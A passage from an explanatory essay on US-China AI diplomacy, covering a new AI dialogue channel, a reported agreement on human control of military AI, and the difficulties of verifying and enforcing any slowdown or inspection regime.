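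Bessent said in November that the two countries were setting up the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, he said they had agreed that AI should never take major military action without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The agreement would also be very hard to verify, because a drone that waits for a human's approval looks the same from outside as one that does not.

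The United States and China are still competing as they cooperate. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

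An incident channel could still help with verification later. If American intelligence already knows about an accident at a Chinese laboratory and China reports it honestly, the report is some evidence of how China would behave under a stricter agreement. If China conceals the accident, the United States has learned something useful while risking very little. China can test American honesty in the same way.

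### Why sceptics expect an agreement to fail

Sceptics doubt that either government could bear the uncertainty for long. Mint reports their view that even a feasible pause would not last, because the United States and China are desperately afraid of falling behind each other. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He said China is behind in AI but close enough to think it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

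The distrust is mutual. "No company will actually slow down," the Chinese telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said of the American proposals. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) took the remarks from the state newspaper Global Times. The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, a Russian report based on The Washington Post, says a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused American AI executives of spreading "threat narratives". If Chinese officials think a slowdown is a trick to preserve the American lead, they may feel entitled to cheat, as Alibek's colleagues did.

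Inspectors can also be spies. A Chinese inspector inside an American laboratory might learn how to train a better model, and an American in a Chinese data centre might identify targets for sabotage. Methods that reveal only whether a breach has occurred would reduce this danger, but each side would have to believe that the other had not tampered with the equipment.

An agreement might also bind the United States more tightly than China. American employees talk to journalists and can sue their employers, while a Chinese engineer who exposed a secret state project would risk prison. The Soviet programme stayed secret for years even though tens of thousands of people were involved. Satellite images and chip records would make up for some of this difference, since they do not depend on anyone's willingness to talk.

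A government may not respond to a breach even when it has good evidence. For more than a decade, American officials suspected the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but they had no way to make it comply. A government that has paused its own AI industry may be slow to admit that the pause has failed, especially if the evidence is secret and the rival has an innocent explanation. The two sides could agree beforehand on what would count as a breach and how each could respond, such as by resuming development at once, but a government might still hesitate.

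The hardest objection to answer is that a cheater might move too fast for inspectors to catch. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a hidden project might gain a decisive lead in three months, where it would once have needed a year or more, and quarterly checks would then fail more often than not. Inspectors could monitor chips continuously instead, but no equipment yet exists for this that either government would trust. Until such equipment exists, the cheating objection is strong against an agreement that would let both countries keep their largest data centres running and rely on each other's word about what the chips were doing. It is much weaker against sharing safety tests or reporting incidents, because cheating on those would gain a country very little.
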